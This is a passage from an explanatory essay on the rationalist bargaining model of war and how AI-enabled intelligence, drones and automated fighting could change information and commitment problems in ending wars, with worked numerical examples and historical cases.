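# How advanced AI could change information and commitment problems in ending wars

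## The bargaining model of why wars start and end

War termination is the process by which a war ends, through a settlement, a ceasefire or the defeat of one side. Most political scientists who study it use the bargaining model of war, which treats fighting as a costly part of a negotiation over territory, policy or some other prize. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how this model displaced the older view that states went to war because victory was worth the losses. *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?* (Johnson, 2026), written for the US Army War College, explains the model by comparing war to haggling over a used car. In this model, states fail to settle because they cannot learn each other's true strength and determination, or because they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

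Advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as today's strongest models that can analyse, forecast, plan and act with little supervision, could affect both information and commitment problems. Governments could use it to estimate an enemy's strength and how long it will hold out, or to forecast how a war will go if it continues. They could use it to monitor a ceasefire line and trigger penalties against a side that breaks an agreement. AI also plans operations and steers weapons, which may change what a battle reveals about the two sides and how fast the balance of power between them shifts. Most claims about how these uses would affect the length of wars are inferred from the bargaining model, with little direct observation to support them, so their reliability depends heavily on the model's accuracy.

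### The puzzle and the bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars keep happening even though they are costly. Both sides know about the costs beforehand, so both have a reason to look for a deal that gives each roughly what war would give it without the fighting. Fearon argues that war is therefore not explained by each side expecting to gain more than it would lose, since even a victor who came out ahead would have done better to get the same result peacefully. The absence of a world government explains why nobody stops a state from using force, but not why a state would choose such a costly method.

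Suppose, for example, that two states, A and B, contest territory worth 100 to each. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A would win with probability 0.6, and the war would cost A 10 and B 15. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A on average, and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. A does better than war with any share above 50, and B does better with any share above 25, which leaves A less than 75. Both states therefore do better than war with any split that gives A between 50 and 75. These splits are the bargaining range, and its width of 25 equals the total value the war would destroy (10 + 15).

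If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would run from 70 to 95. B would get a much worse deal, but there would still be a deal. This is why, on the bargaining model, a lopsided balance of power does not by itself produce war. The costs in the example measure losses relative to what is at stake, so a state that cares intensely about the territory has a low cost even if it expects to lose many soldiers. Resolve is the willingness to bear costs for the stake. At the original odds, a more resolved B, with a cost of 5 instead of 15, would insist on at least 35 for itself.

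Fearon's proof that there is always a range of settlements both sides prefer to war needs three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it. Both sides must be risk-neutral or risk-averse, meaning that they value half the territory for certain at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. And they must be able to divide the stake finely enough to reach a settlement within the range. None of these assumptions seems very demanding, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been risk-seeking. The remaining question is why states fail to settle when such a range exists.

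### Private information and the incentive to misrepresent

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Suppose A knows everything in the example except whether B's cost is 15 or 5, and makes a single demand that B either accepts or answers with war. A less resolved B, with a cost of 15, will let A have up to 75, while a more resolved B, with a cost of 5, will let A have only up to 65. If A demands 65, B is certain to accept. If A demands 75, the less resolved B will accept, but the more resolved B will fight, and war is worth only 50 to A.

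A does better on average with the larger demand whenever it puts the chance of facing the less resolved opponent above 0.6. At 0.7, A expects 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 50 = 67.5, slightly more than the safe 65, but it accepts a 30 per cent risk of war. Political scientists call this kind of demand screening because the reply separates less resolved opponents from more resolved ones. Fearon shows more generally that if A's own costs of fighting are low enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

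A can't learn how resolved B is by asking, because the less resolved B would lie. By passing itself off as the more resolved one, it would get A to lower its demand from 75 to 65 and so gain 10. Both kinds of B would therefore give the same answer, and A would learn nothing from it. This gain is the incentive to misrepresent. Fearon's explanation needs it as much as it needs B's private information, since two states that merely lacked information could solve the problem by talking. In his model, an announcement that B loses nothing by making changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war.

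B can show its resolve more convincingly with a costly signal, which is an act, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance, that a less resolved B would not find worthwhile. But the acts that convince A often make war more likely.

The crisis of July 1914 shows how hard it is to communicate resolve. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have sent the same warning if it had been bluffing.

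Strength can be as hard to convey. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their chances of winning added up to more than one, which is called mutual optimism. A little mutual optimism doesn't prevent a settlement. In the example, A and B can still find a split as long as their estimates add up to no more than 1.25, because the 25 they save by not fighting covers the disagreement. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the Far East and knew how much its own untested army had improved, but it could hardly share this. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the army, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to win.

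### Commitment problems and indivisible stakes

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides, but both know that at least one would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when both sides are fully informed. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a shoot-out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on a truce.

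The same thing can happen to A and B if attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 when it strikes first and only 0.45 when B does. A will now attack unless the deal gives it at least 65. B will attack unless it keeps at least 40, which leaves at most 60 for A, so no split satisfies both. Both would still do better under a 60–40 division that held than in a war where both attack at once, which is worth 50 to A and 25 to B as before. But neither can count on the other to keep to the division. Fearon doubts that surprise attack often matters this much on its own. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other obstacles worse.

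Commitment problems also arise when one side is growing stronger, or when the thing it asks for would make it stronger. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The islands were minor, but the Finnish government refused because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more. On Fearon's reading, neither government wanted the Winter War that followed. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces such cases to a common cause, large and rapid shifts in power.

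Fearon's third possible obstacle is an indivisible stake, one that the two sides cannot share. If A and B cannot split the territory, one of them must get nothing and would rather fight, since war is worth 50 to A and 25 to B. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which of two princes should take the Spanish throne, and they could not divide it. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many wars, because states can pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it. Where such solutions fail, the reason is usually domestic politics, as in Spain, where the princes could have alternated as king but Spaniards found the idea unthinkable.

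Powell argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem rather than a separate obstacle. If A and B draw lots for the whole territory and A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. Both prefer this to war, even though the territory stays undivided. But if B loses the draw, it holds nothing, while a war would still be worth 25 to it. B would then have good reason to break the agreement, and A knows this in advance. Powell compares the draw to arbitration between two firms, which saves both the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot then go to court.

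This logical point does not make it easier to propose a lottery for a holy city. But it implies that anything that makes agreements enforceable would, in theory, help settle disputes over thrones and shrines as well as ordinary territory.

### How a war ends

Fearon's 1995 article models war as a single lottery in which the winner takes the prize, so it leaves out bargaining after fighting begins. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, objects that nearly all real wars end because the two sides agree to stop, not because one of them can no longer fight. Min (2025), in *Words of War*, finds that two-thirds of interstate wars over the past two centuries ended through negotiated agreement. This share may be lower than Wagner's "nearly all" because his description also covers states that surrender while they can still fight. On either count, states bargain while they fight. Reiter (2004), in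 *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War*, accordingly treats the start, conduct and end of a war as one bargaining process.

Any theory of how wars start must also be able to account for how they end. If A and B went to war in spring because they could not agree, and they sign a treaty in autumn, the theory must explain what changed in between. The general answer, as Lake and Wan put it, is that a war can end once the obstacle that caused it is gone. Otherwise, it continues until one side collapses.

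Fighting reveals private information fairly naturally, because battles are hard to fake. Slantchev (2003) argues in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* that a war that began in disagreement about strength ends when the opponents have learned enough about each other. The Russo-Japanese War fits this account well. Russia stayed confident through a string of defeats until it lost the battle of Mukden in March 1905 and a fleet at Tsushima in May. The tsar then accepted American mediation, and twelve sessions in August produced a treaty. Min notes that the talks took up only the last 5 per cent of the war.

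Commitment problems are harder to fit into this scheme. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing accounts do not explain how fighting could resolve one. If B attacked because it could not trust A's promises, a year of fighting does not obviously make those promises more credible. Jackson and Morelli (2009) argue in *The Reasons for Wars* that when enforceable deals are possible and the sides merely lack information, fighting should soon supply that information and let them settle. When no deal is enforceable, the war may last until one side has won or the costs have become overwhelming for everyone.

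Data on how long wars last give some support to the view that commitment problems prolong some of them. Powell cites figures on 78 interstate wars between 1816 and 1985, which lasted about fifteen months on average; only 13 lasted three years or more. Civil wars often last longer; of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a decade of fighting, the two sides are unlikely to still be ignorant of each other's strength. The inference to a commitment problem is indirect, however, because it rests on ruling out ignorance and not on direct evidence of distrust.

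Learning can also lead to war. Through the 1930s Britain was unsure how much would satisfy Hitler, and it conceded more and more in the hope of finding out. Powell argues that Britain fought because, after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, its leaders grew steadily more confident that Hitler wanted more than they were willing to concede. A purely informational account would instead say that war came because Britain underestimated his demands and offered too little. If Powell is right, better information brings peace only where there is a deal that both sides could trust.

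Negotiations also don't follow the battlefield as closely as the simplest models suggest. Min's data on 92 interstate wars include 189 rounds of talks, and 49 of them, about a quarter, led directly to the end of hostilities. Some of the rest were insincere. Two rounds of mediation took up more than half of the Falklands War of 1982 while Britain shipped its forces south. The war ended when the Argentine garrison surrendered.

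Wars can also go through long stretches in which nobody makes a serious offer. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) explains these by combining the information and commitment problems. A rebel group that accepts a modest offer reveals that it is weak, and the government, which cannot commit to its offer, may then cut it. Weak rebels who foresee this keep fighting.

### Objections to the rationalist approach

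The model so far treats a state as a single actor that weighs gains and losses correctly, but leaders can gain from wars that ruin their countries. Fearon calls such cases very important in practice but leaves them out of his article, while Jackson and Morelli add them to the list of bargaining failures. Rationalists respond by replacing the country's gains and losses in the model with the leader's.

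In the running example, if A's leader bears none of the war's costs, fighting is worth 60 to that leader instead of 50, and the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks to between 60 and 75. If victory would also bring the leader glory or safety in office worth 30, fighting is worth 0.6 × 130 = 78, which is more than the 75 that B would concede at most. The model can therefore accommodate a leader who gains from war. But in the second case no deal is acceptable to both sides, so better intelligence or enforcement cannot produce a settlement unless somebody changes what the leader stands to gain.

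Domestic politics raises a wider difficulty, because a government has to keep the support of factions, voters and generals. Jackson and Morelli describe the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as a negotiation among many groups on each side, where some coalition can wreck any agreement. Rationalists respond by looking for failed bargains within states as well as between them, and Lake and Wan list a growing literature of this kind on leaders, publics and advisers. But the more freely an analyst can choose whose incentives count, the easier it is to make any war look rational afterwards. Jackson and Morelli warn that the approach becomes a tautology unless the analyst keeps to some natural account of what people want.

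The objection from psychology goes deeper, and the rationalist reply to it is the least complete. Two military staffs can study the same evidence and reach different conclusions, through wishful thinking or because war is too complicated to predict. The problem is then misperception, a belief that is wrong given the available evidence, rather than a lack of evidence. Fearon replies, fairly, that nobody can tell how much irrationality matters without first working out what rational states would do. But he also concedes that limited powers of reasoning may explain disagreements about strength better than secrets do. If hidden strength were a major cause of war, leaders in a crisis should lower their own estimates of winning when the other side stands firm. Fearon knows of no clear case in which they did, although they often revise their views of an opponent's resolve. Lake and Wan call the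 doubt about rationality the major challenge to the theory, and point to some progress on models with flawed decision-makers.

Jackson and Morelli argue that bargaining can be possible even in wars fought for religion, revenge or the destruction of a people, because rationality concerns how people pursue their aims, whatever those are. They add that religious wars often turn out to involve ordinary aims too. The crusaders divided their conquests into petty principalities and went on fighting each other in Europe, and the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648 with an agreement on territory and toleration. They accept that the theory does not cover a leader who claims only to carry out divine orders, since such a leader is not choosing between options and no offer will change that. They also exclude revenge pursued purely out of anger, though they think such wars are rare.

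A last objection is that secrets and the lack of a world police force cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not, because both are always present and yet most states are at peace most of the time. Fearon grants this. The two obstacles are mechanisms, and whether they produce a war depends on particulars such as the cost of fighting or the size of a coming shift in power. Lake and Wan point out that individual wars should be hard to predict even when those particulars are known. If A cannot find out what B is hiding, an outside observer with no better access to B cannot either.

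## What fighting reveals, and how machine-fought battles change it

By fighting, a government can learn some of what its enemy hid before the war. It sees how the battles go, which offers the enemy rejects and how long the enemy keeps fighting. For Wagner, fighting is therefore part of the bargaining. Following the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz, he separates "absolute" war, in which the sides fight until one of them cannot go on, from the more limited wars that states usually wage. Each side estimates who would win an absolute war, how soon and with what losses, and limited fighting changes those estimates. Wagner's article compares such fighting to an experiment that tests rival hypotheses about an absolute war, as quoted in Wikisum's *Wagner*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article.

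What fighting reveals depends on what the two sides risk. When machines do more of the fighting, battle results may become harder to interpret, and holding out may require too little sacrifice to prove a side's resolve.

### Battle results

Battles are hard to fake. Ramsay (2008) explains in *Settling It on the Field* that a government can make outrageous demands in negotiations or leak false intelligence, but its army can't pretend in combat to have better leaders or equipment than it has.

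Slantchev builds this into a formal model. Two states fight over a series of military objectives, one battle at a time. One of them proposes a division of the prize. If the other refuses, they fight a battle, and then the state that refused makes a proposal. They continue until they agree or one side wins outright. The states settle without fighting when both know the odds of winning a battle. If one of them doesn't know the odds, it revises its estimate after every battle.

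A and B again dispute a territory worth 100, with war costs of 10 for A and 15 for B, but A is now unsure of B's strength rather than its resolve. A would win with probability 0.6 against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong one, and it starts out 60 per cent sure that B is weak. For simplicity, the same odds apply to each battle, so A would lose a battle to a weak B with probability 0.4 and to a strong B with probability 0.7. After one defeat, A's belief that B is weak falls from 0.6 to (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7), or about 0.46. A second defeat lowers it to 0.33, but a victory in the third battle would raise it to 0.49.

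So A learns, but slowly and with reversals. Weak armies sometimes win, and battle results alone can make A nearly certain about B but never completely certain. Generals also disagree about what a given battle showed. A battle also changes both the military position and the loser's beliefs, so the winner may raise its demands just as the loser becomes more willing to concede. Slantchev thinks this helps explain why armies so often rush to take ground just before an armistice.

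According to Slantchev's principle of convergence, fighting provides no more useful information once the two sides roughly agree on how likely each outcome is. They don't have to agree on who will win. A state can therefore sign a peace without believing that it faces defeat, and it can even start a war that it expects to lose. If A mistakes a weak B for a strong one, A will leave B 55 in a settlement, instead of the 25 it would leave if it were well informed. That difference can make a short losing war worthwhile for B.

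### Offers and refusals

Proposals are much easier to fake than battles, since a weak B can make the same demands as a strong one. But B has to keep fighting if it refuses an offer, so A can learn about B from whether it refuses.

A weak B would get 40 − 15 = 25 from war, so it will let A have up to 75. A strong B would get 70 − 15 = 55, so it will let A have only 45. A can safely demand 45, or it can demand 75 and fight if B is strong. Fighting a strong B is worth 30 − 10 = 20 to A. If q is the probability that B is weak, demanding 75 is worth 75q + 20(1 − q), which is more than 45 when q is above 5/11, or about 0.45. When q is 0.6, demanding 75 is worth 53, so A does so and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war.

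If A learned only from battles, it would still demand 75 after one defeat, because 0.46 is just above 5/11. After two defeats in a row it would settle for 45. A can learn faster from a refusal if only a strong B would turn down 75. A single refusal then reveals that B is strong, and A lowers its demand at once. But a weak B, knowing this, could refuse once to get the demand down from 75 to 45, and a gain of 30 may well be worth one lost battle.

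Slantchev nonetheless concluded in a 2003 article that bargaining behaviour reveals more than the battlefield does. In his model, B can be weak, moderately strong or very strong. A weak B accepts A's opening offer. A moderately strong B refuses it and makes a counteroffer that A accepts. A very strong B instead demands so much that A has to refuse, and then settles in the next round. Three years later Slantchev published a correction, because the proof was wrong about what A would believe after a reasonable counteroffer. A would know that the counteroffer came from a moderately strong B and would hold out for better terms. A patient, moderately strong B would therefore do better to make an impossible demand as well and wait for A's next offer. A can still learn from which of its own offers B refuses, but it learns less from B's proposals than the original article suggested.

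Langlois and Langlois (2011) raise a broader doubt in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* Most models of wartime bargaining make the sides take turns, so each refusal causes a fixed delay. Langlois and Langlois find that rivals who can make offers at any time hold on to extreme demands in the hope that the other will give in, and start to compromise only after much of the war is over. Fearon's model produces a similar pattern for a different reason, which is that weak rebels turn down decent offers for fear of worse ones later. The government can't tell weak rebels from strong ones by what they accept. It has to watch how long they last, and if they last long enough, it makes an offer good enough for both types.

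### Endurance

How long B must hold out to prove its strength depends on how much a weak B would gain by bluffing and how much it would lose by fighting on. In the example, a weak B gains 30 if A takes it for strong. Suppose, leaving battle results aside, that a weak B loses 3 in each month of fighting and a strong B loses 1. A weak B could then bluff for nine months, lose 27 and still come out ahead, but ten months would use up the whole gain. A strong B would lose only 10 in ten months and end up 20 better off. A has no reason to give way after five months, because B may still be bluffing, but after ten months A can believe that B is strong.

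If automation halves the monthly cost of fighting, to 1.5 for a weak B and 0.5 for a strong B, a weak B can gain by bluffing until the twentieth month. A strong B must therefore fight for twenty months to prove its strength, twice as long as before, though its total cost is still 10.

How long B must fight to prove it is strong depends on what fighting costs a weak B. If automation made fighting cheaper only for a strong B, ten months would still be enough, and the strong B would save money. But suppose machines brought a weak B's costs down to the strong B's level, so that both paid 0.5 a month. It would then take sixty months to make a bluff unprofitable, and by then the strong B would also have spent its whole gain, so no length of war would be both convincing and worthwhile. Something like this could happen if drones let a country with few willing soldiers keep up a war as easily as a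 country with many.

### Evidence from past wars

The statistical studies of learning in battle cover wars that people fought, mostly without automation. Ramsay's study was an early attempt to examine this learning battle by battle. Previous tests had used whole wars or single years of war. The study uses the twentieth-century battles in CDB90, a US Army data set, and a regression method that makes few assumptions about the shape of each relationship.

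The shape matters because two accounts of what states learn from battles imply different shapes. If the sides are learning about their chances of winning, they should become more likely to stop as they get more information from the battlefield. If battles mainly expose bluffs about resolve, the chance of peace should rise at first and then fall, because the bluffers drop out early and leave only states that would have fought anyway. Ramsay also tests whether wars end sooner when one side is far more powerful, when losses are very uneven, or when a battle breaks sharply with the previous trend, as in the sudden reversal at Mount Hermon in the October War of 1973. Ramsay describes the results as consistent with many of the intuitive claims in the literature.

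The data support only limited conclusions, however. They leave out naval battles, so their record of the Russo-Japanese War ends at Mukden and omits Russia's disastrous defeat at Tsushima. Most of the wars involve Western powers or Israel. Okinawa alone accounts for more than twenty battles, while the Winter War between the Soviet Union and Finland accounts for one. The full collection goes back to 1600, and Desch, a critic of the data set, cites a spot check of eight of its battles that found a poor match with the historical record. Ramsay replies that records of twentieth-century battles are better, which is probably true but doesn't fill the gaps in coverage.

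Coverage is much less of a problem in Weisiger's *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016), which estimates when each country's battle deaths occurred in every interstate war on the standard academic list, the Correlates of War. Weisiger concludes that a settlement becomes more likely after extensive fighting, but not after short bursts of intense fighting, and that countries are readier to make concessions after their battlefield results have worsened. This is roughly what one would expect if single battles are poor evidence and governments need a long run of them. It is less clear that learning explains the concessions, because a country whose position has worsened has reason to accept less even if it has learned nothing about the enemy.

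Weisiger also finds that new leaders are sometimes part of the process, especially in autocracies. Leaders with no political ties to whoever was in power when the war began are more likely to take over when it is going badly, and more likely to end it. The information may have been available for some time before anyone in office was willing to act on it. Better evidence about the enemy would not have ended such a war sooner unless it also led to an earlier change of leader.

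Both studies would be hard to repeat for a war between machines. When soldiers do the fighting, deaths are a reasonable measure of how much has taken place. If most of the losses were drones, two armies could fight hard and learn a good deal about each other with few people dying.

### Automation in the bargaining model

In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) examines how military AI affects each part of the bargaining model: power, costs, demands and uncertainty. Other writing on military AI tends to focus on how much stronger it makes an army. Lindsay, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote the paper as a short response for an economics conference. The argument is theoretical, with very little data. Lindsay assumes for the sake of argument that automation makes armies fight better, but doubts that it will in practice.

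If AI makes A stronger and B knows it, B should concede more rather than fight. But many military uses of AI depend on speed, stealth and surprise, and A can't show B such a capability without helping B to counter it. Suppose a secret system raises A's chance of beating a weak B from 0.6 to 0.9. A now insists on at least 80. B still believes the old odds and will concede no more than 75, so they fight, even though B would have conceded more had it known. B would then learn of A's advantage from the opening battles, which would bring a settlement closer unless B found a counter in the meantime.

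Lower costs are the more worrying change. If both sides' costs halve, to 5 and 7.5, war against a weak B is worth 55 to A and 32.5 to B. The bargaining range shrinks from 50–75 to 55–67.5. A deal is still possible, but the two sides have only half as much room to disagree about their chances of winning.

Halving the costs of fighting also makes A more willing to risk war. A's safe demand is now 37.5, its risky demand is 67.5, and war with a strong B is worth 25 to it. A does better with the risky demand whenever it thinks the probability that B is weak is above 5/17, or about 0.29, down from 0.45. If A put that probability at 0.4, it would have made the safe demand before but would now risk war. Once war began, a strong B would need twenty months instead of ten to prove its strength. With these numbers, lower costs make war both more likely and longer in the model, but no study has observed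 this in a war between automated armies.

Automation could also raise costs, since it helps armies destroy things. If A's cost fell to 5 while B's rose to 30, the range would run from 55 to 90, and A could extract large concessions by threatening to punish B. AI narrows the range if it does more to protect the forces that use it than to hurt their targets, and widens it if it does the reverse.

Lindsay's most distinctive point is that fighting with machines hides a state's resolve. To make a threat believable, a state has to show that it is willing to suffer to carry it out, and sending only machines doesn't show this. Its opponent can't tell whether it relies on machines because they work best or because it couldn't bear to lose soldiers. The opponent therefore has reason to look for another test of resolve, and Lindsay suggests that it may turn from fighting robots to killing civilians.

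However, Lindsay cites Amy Zegart's *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2018) for the possibility that an attacker could punish an opponent without loss to itself. If A loses almost nothing by striking, it needs no resolve to continue, and B can believe its threat of further strikes. But B may still doubt that A would send soldiers to take and hold the territory, and in a dispute over land that is usually the threat that matters. For A to need no resolve at all, machines would have to be able to occupy ground as well as bombard it.

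AI may also give states more to fight over. If it adds to military power, the chips, data and skilled people behind it become worth contesting, and Lindsay notes that Taiwan's chip factories might make the island matter more to the United States. Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the costs of fighting. If the territory were worth 200 and the original costs stayed at 10 and 15, the range would run from 110 to 135, or 55 to 67.5 per cent of the whole, the same share as when the costs halved.

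Lindsay expects clashes between automated forces to be chaotic and their results hard to predict, which would make battles weaker evidence. Suppose that A's odds for the whole war stayed the same, but that it won a single battle with probability 0.5 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one. A would then lower its demand from 75 to 45 only after four defeats in a row, instead of two. Machines might also fight more battles in a month, so the four defeats need not take any longer. But if engineers rewrote the software between battles, past results would be less useful for predicting the next one. Slantchev allows for this kind of innovation and thinks it could prolong a war if the side that improves raises its demands, or shorten it if a weak opponent sees that it can no longer win concessions.

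Lindsay concludes that the overall effect is indeterminate, because AI changes all four parts of the model at once and governments will choose to use it for different ends. A government that wants to exploit a military lead must accept a greater risk of war, while one that wants stability may have to give up some influence. This conclusion seems right as far as the theory goes, but it leaves room for conditional claims. A fairly robust one is that if automation reduces what both sides lose by fighting and changes nothing else, there are fewer deals that both would accept.

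### Drones in Pakistan and Ukraine

For evidence on resolve, Lindsay cites *The Drawbacks of Drones* (2022), a study of militant violence in Pakistan by Erik Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh. Militants under drone attack tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians. Lindsay's argument predicts this, but the militants could also have wanted revenge, or attacked civilians because they could not reach the drones' operators. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing what the militants believed about their enemy's willingness to take losses. The case also differs from a war between two automated armies, since only one side had drones.

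The war in Ukraine is closer to a machine-fought one, because the Russian and Ukrainian armies both use drones on a large scale. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026), an October report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes both sides flying AI-powered drones. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, fears that by 2027 AI may be taking the lead in battlefield decisions.

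Lindsay observes that both sides in the war have used drones for attrition, which has made the contest of pain and endurance worse. Armies adapt to deadlier weapons by spreading out and fighting in more complicated ways, which makes coordination harder and people with good judgement more valuable. Lindsay expects AI to intensify this trend. If that is right, the example's assumption of halved costs is wrong for a war like this one, at least so far.

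This is evidence against the premise that automation lowers the cost of war, but not against the inference that wars would be harder to settle if they cost less. If drones have raised the cost of fighting for both sides, the model implies that more deals would be acceptable to both and that each side could prove its resolve sooner. The war in Ukraine was nonetheless still going on in late October 2026. Other obstacles could explain this, including fear that the other side would break any settlement. But the length of the war is not evidence that low-cost fighting prolongs wars.

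### Long wars

Powell (2006) doubts that ignorance of the enemy can explain wars that last many years, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, say that explaining them this way is "surely stretching the theory". The original example supports their view. A strong B proves its strength in ten months, so uncertainty about it could not keep a war going for ten years. A weak B would find it worthwhile to bluff for 120 months only if it lost no more than 0.25 a month by fighting, a twelfth of the original figure.

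Powell's objection rests on wars in which people were dying all the time. It would be weaker for a war that neither side found very painful, as a war between machines might be. If fighting did little enough harm to either side, two states could fight for years without either proving anything by holding out.

They would still see the results of their battles, and that evidence would accumulate however little the battles cost. Suppose A and a strong B fight one battle a month. At the original odds, A would typically win six of the first twenty and by then be less than 4 per cent sure that B was weak, so the war should have ended long before. At the more chaotic odds of 0.5 and 0.4, A would typically win eight of the twenty and still think B as likely to be weak as strong. A cheap war would therefore drag on for lack of information only if its battles also revealed very little. Lindsay gives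 reasons to expect this of automated forces but no measurements.

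## AI-enabled intelligence about strength and resolve

If battles between machines reveal little, a government might try to learn about its enemy without fighting, as commanders have sometimes done. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) describes an example from the American Civil War. In September 1862, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a far smaller Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, and demanded its surrender. The Union commander, John Wilder, had just beaten off one attack and thought the Confederates might be bluffing, so he asked to see their army. A Confederate general rode along the lines with him while he counted the guns, and Wilder then surrendered without another battle.

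AI could let each side make such counts routinely and without the enemy's permission. Whether this would end wars sooner depends on what AI can count, how often it is wrong, and whether each side knows what the other has found out.

### What can be counted and what has to be inferred

Satellites, drones and intercepted signals produce far more material than human analysts can review. AI can search it for tanks, ammunition stocks, rail traffic and signs of factory output. Better sensors have made a large difference before. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that reconnaissance satellites ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence about the other side.

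Resolve, the cohesion of an army and the plans of its generals don't show up in photographs. Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983), as summarised in the lecture slides *Uncertainty*, treats the intangible parts of military power as especially easy to misjudge, including morale, leadership, doctrine and the will to divert resources to the army. AI can look for indirect evidence of these, for example in desertions, intercepted calls or how officials talk in public. But unlike a count of tanks, which an analyst can check against another photograph, an estimate of how long a government will hold out may be impossible to check until the government gives in.

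Better counts of an enemy's forces can therefore leave much of the information problem unsolved. In the original screening example, A accepted a 30 per cent risk of war because it was unsure of B's resolve. It already knew its exact odds of winning, so a perfect inventory of B's army would not have changed that risk.

### A signal that is right nine times in ten

The effect of better intelligence is easy to calculate when the unknown is strength. In the earlier example, B will let A have up to 75 if B is weak but only 45 if it is strong, and A risks demanding 75 when it thinks the probability that B is weak is above about 0.45. A now gets an AI system that classifies B correctly 90 per cent of the time, whether B is weak or strong.

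Suppose A starts out 60 per cent sure that B is weak. Without the system, A demands 75 and the risk of war is 40 per cent. If the system classifies B as weak, A's confidence that B is weak rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or 0.93, and A still demands 75. If the system classifies B as strong, that confidence falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or 0.14, and A demands only 45. War now happens only when B is strong and the system misclassifies it as weak, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 per cent.

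If A starts out only 40 per cent sure that B is weak, the same system makes war more likely. Without the system, A demands 45 and avoids war. A finding that B is weak raises A's confidence to 86 per cent, so A demands 75 instead. But the system wrongly identifies one strong B in ten as weak, so the risk of war rises from zero to 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 per cent.

Perfect information would remove the risk in both cases, since A would always ask for exactly what B was willing to give. Between no information and perfect information, the risk does not fall steadily:

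| A's initial belief that B is weak | No signal | 60% accurate | 70% accurate | 90% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 40% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 24% | 18% | 6% | 0% |

For a cautious government, the risk of war is lowest with either no signal or an excellent one, and highest with a signal just accurate enough to act on. At a starting belief of 0.4, A begins to act on the signal once its accuracy passes about 56 per cent, and at that point the risk of war jumps from zero to about 27 per cent.

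A would still want the system. At a starting belief of 0.4, the 90 per cent signal raises what A can expect from 45 to 54.3, because A takes more from weak opponents and rarely suffers from a mistake. The weak B bears most of the loss.

B will also try to deceive the system. A weak B that appears strong gets A to lower its demand by 30, so it would spend up to 30 on decoys and false radio traffic. Suppose A starts with a confidence of 0.6 that B is weak, and the system still recognises 90 per cent of strong Bs. If decoys make more than half of weak Bs look strong, a finding that B is strong no longer lowers A's confidence enough to change its demand. A then asks for 75 whatever the system finds, and the risk of war returns to 40 per cent. Armies have long practised this kind of deception. In 1943 the Allies persuaded German commanders that a large, nonexistent army in the eastern Mediterranean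 was ready to attack Greece, and the Germans moved forces away from Sicily, the real target.

The example also assumes that A knows how often its system is wrong. Errors that A does not know about are a separate danger.

### What a state learns about itself

Governments can be unsure of their own position as well as the enemy's. They may not know what a disputed province would be worth once they had paid to hold it, or how their own army would perform. AI could help with both questions, and two papers from 2026 suggest the results could be very different.

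*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a contest in which two parties escalate until one concedes. The longer they escalate, the greater the accumulated risk of a disaster that neither controls. If disaster strikes before either concedes, both get nothing. Otherwise, the party that concedes gets 1, and its opponent gets 1 plus whatever prevailing is worth to it. Each party has only an estimate of what prevailing would be worth to itself. Sorokin and Winter ask what happens when these estimates become more accurate but their average stays the same.

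Suppose prevailing is worth either 0 or 2 to each party, with equal chances. If neither knows which, both treat it as worth 1. In the model, two parties that both value prevailing at v avoid disaster with probability 2 / (2 + v), or two-thirds here. If each privately learns its true value, then in three-quarters of cases at least one finds prevailing worthless and concedes at once. In the remaining quarter, both value it at 2 and avoid disaster half the time. The overall probability of peace rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 87.5 per cent.

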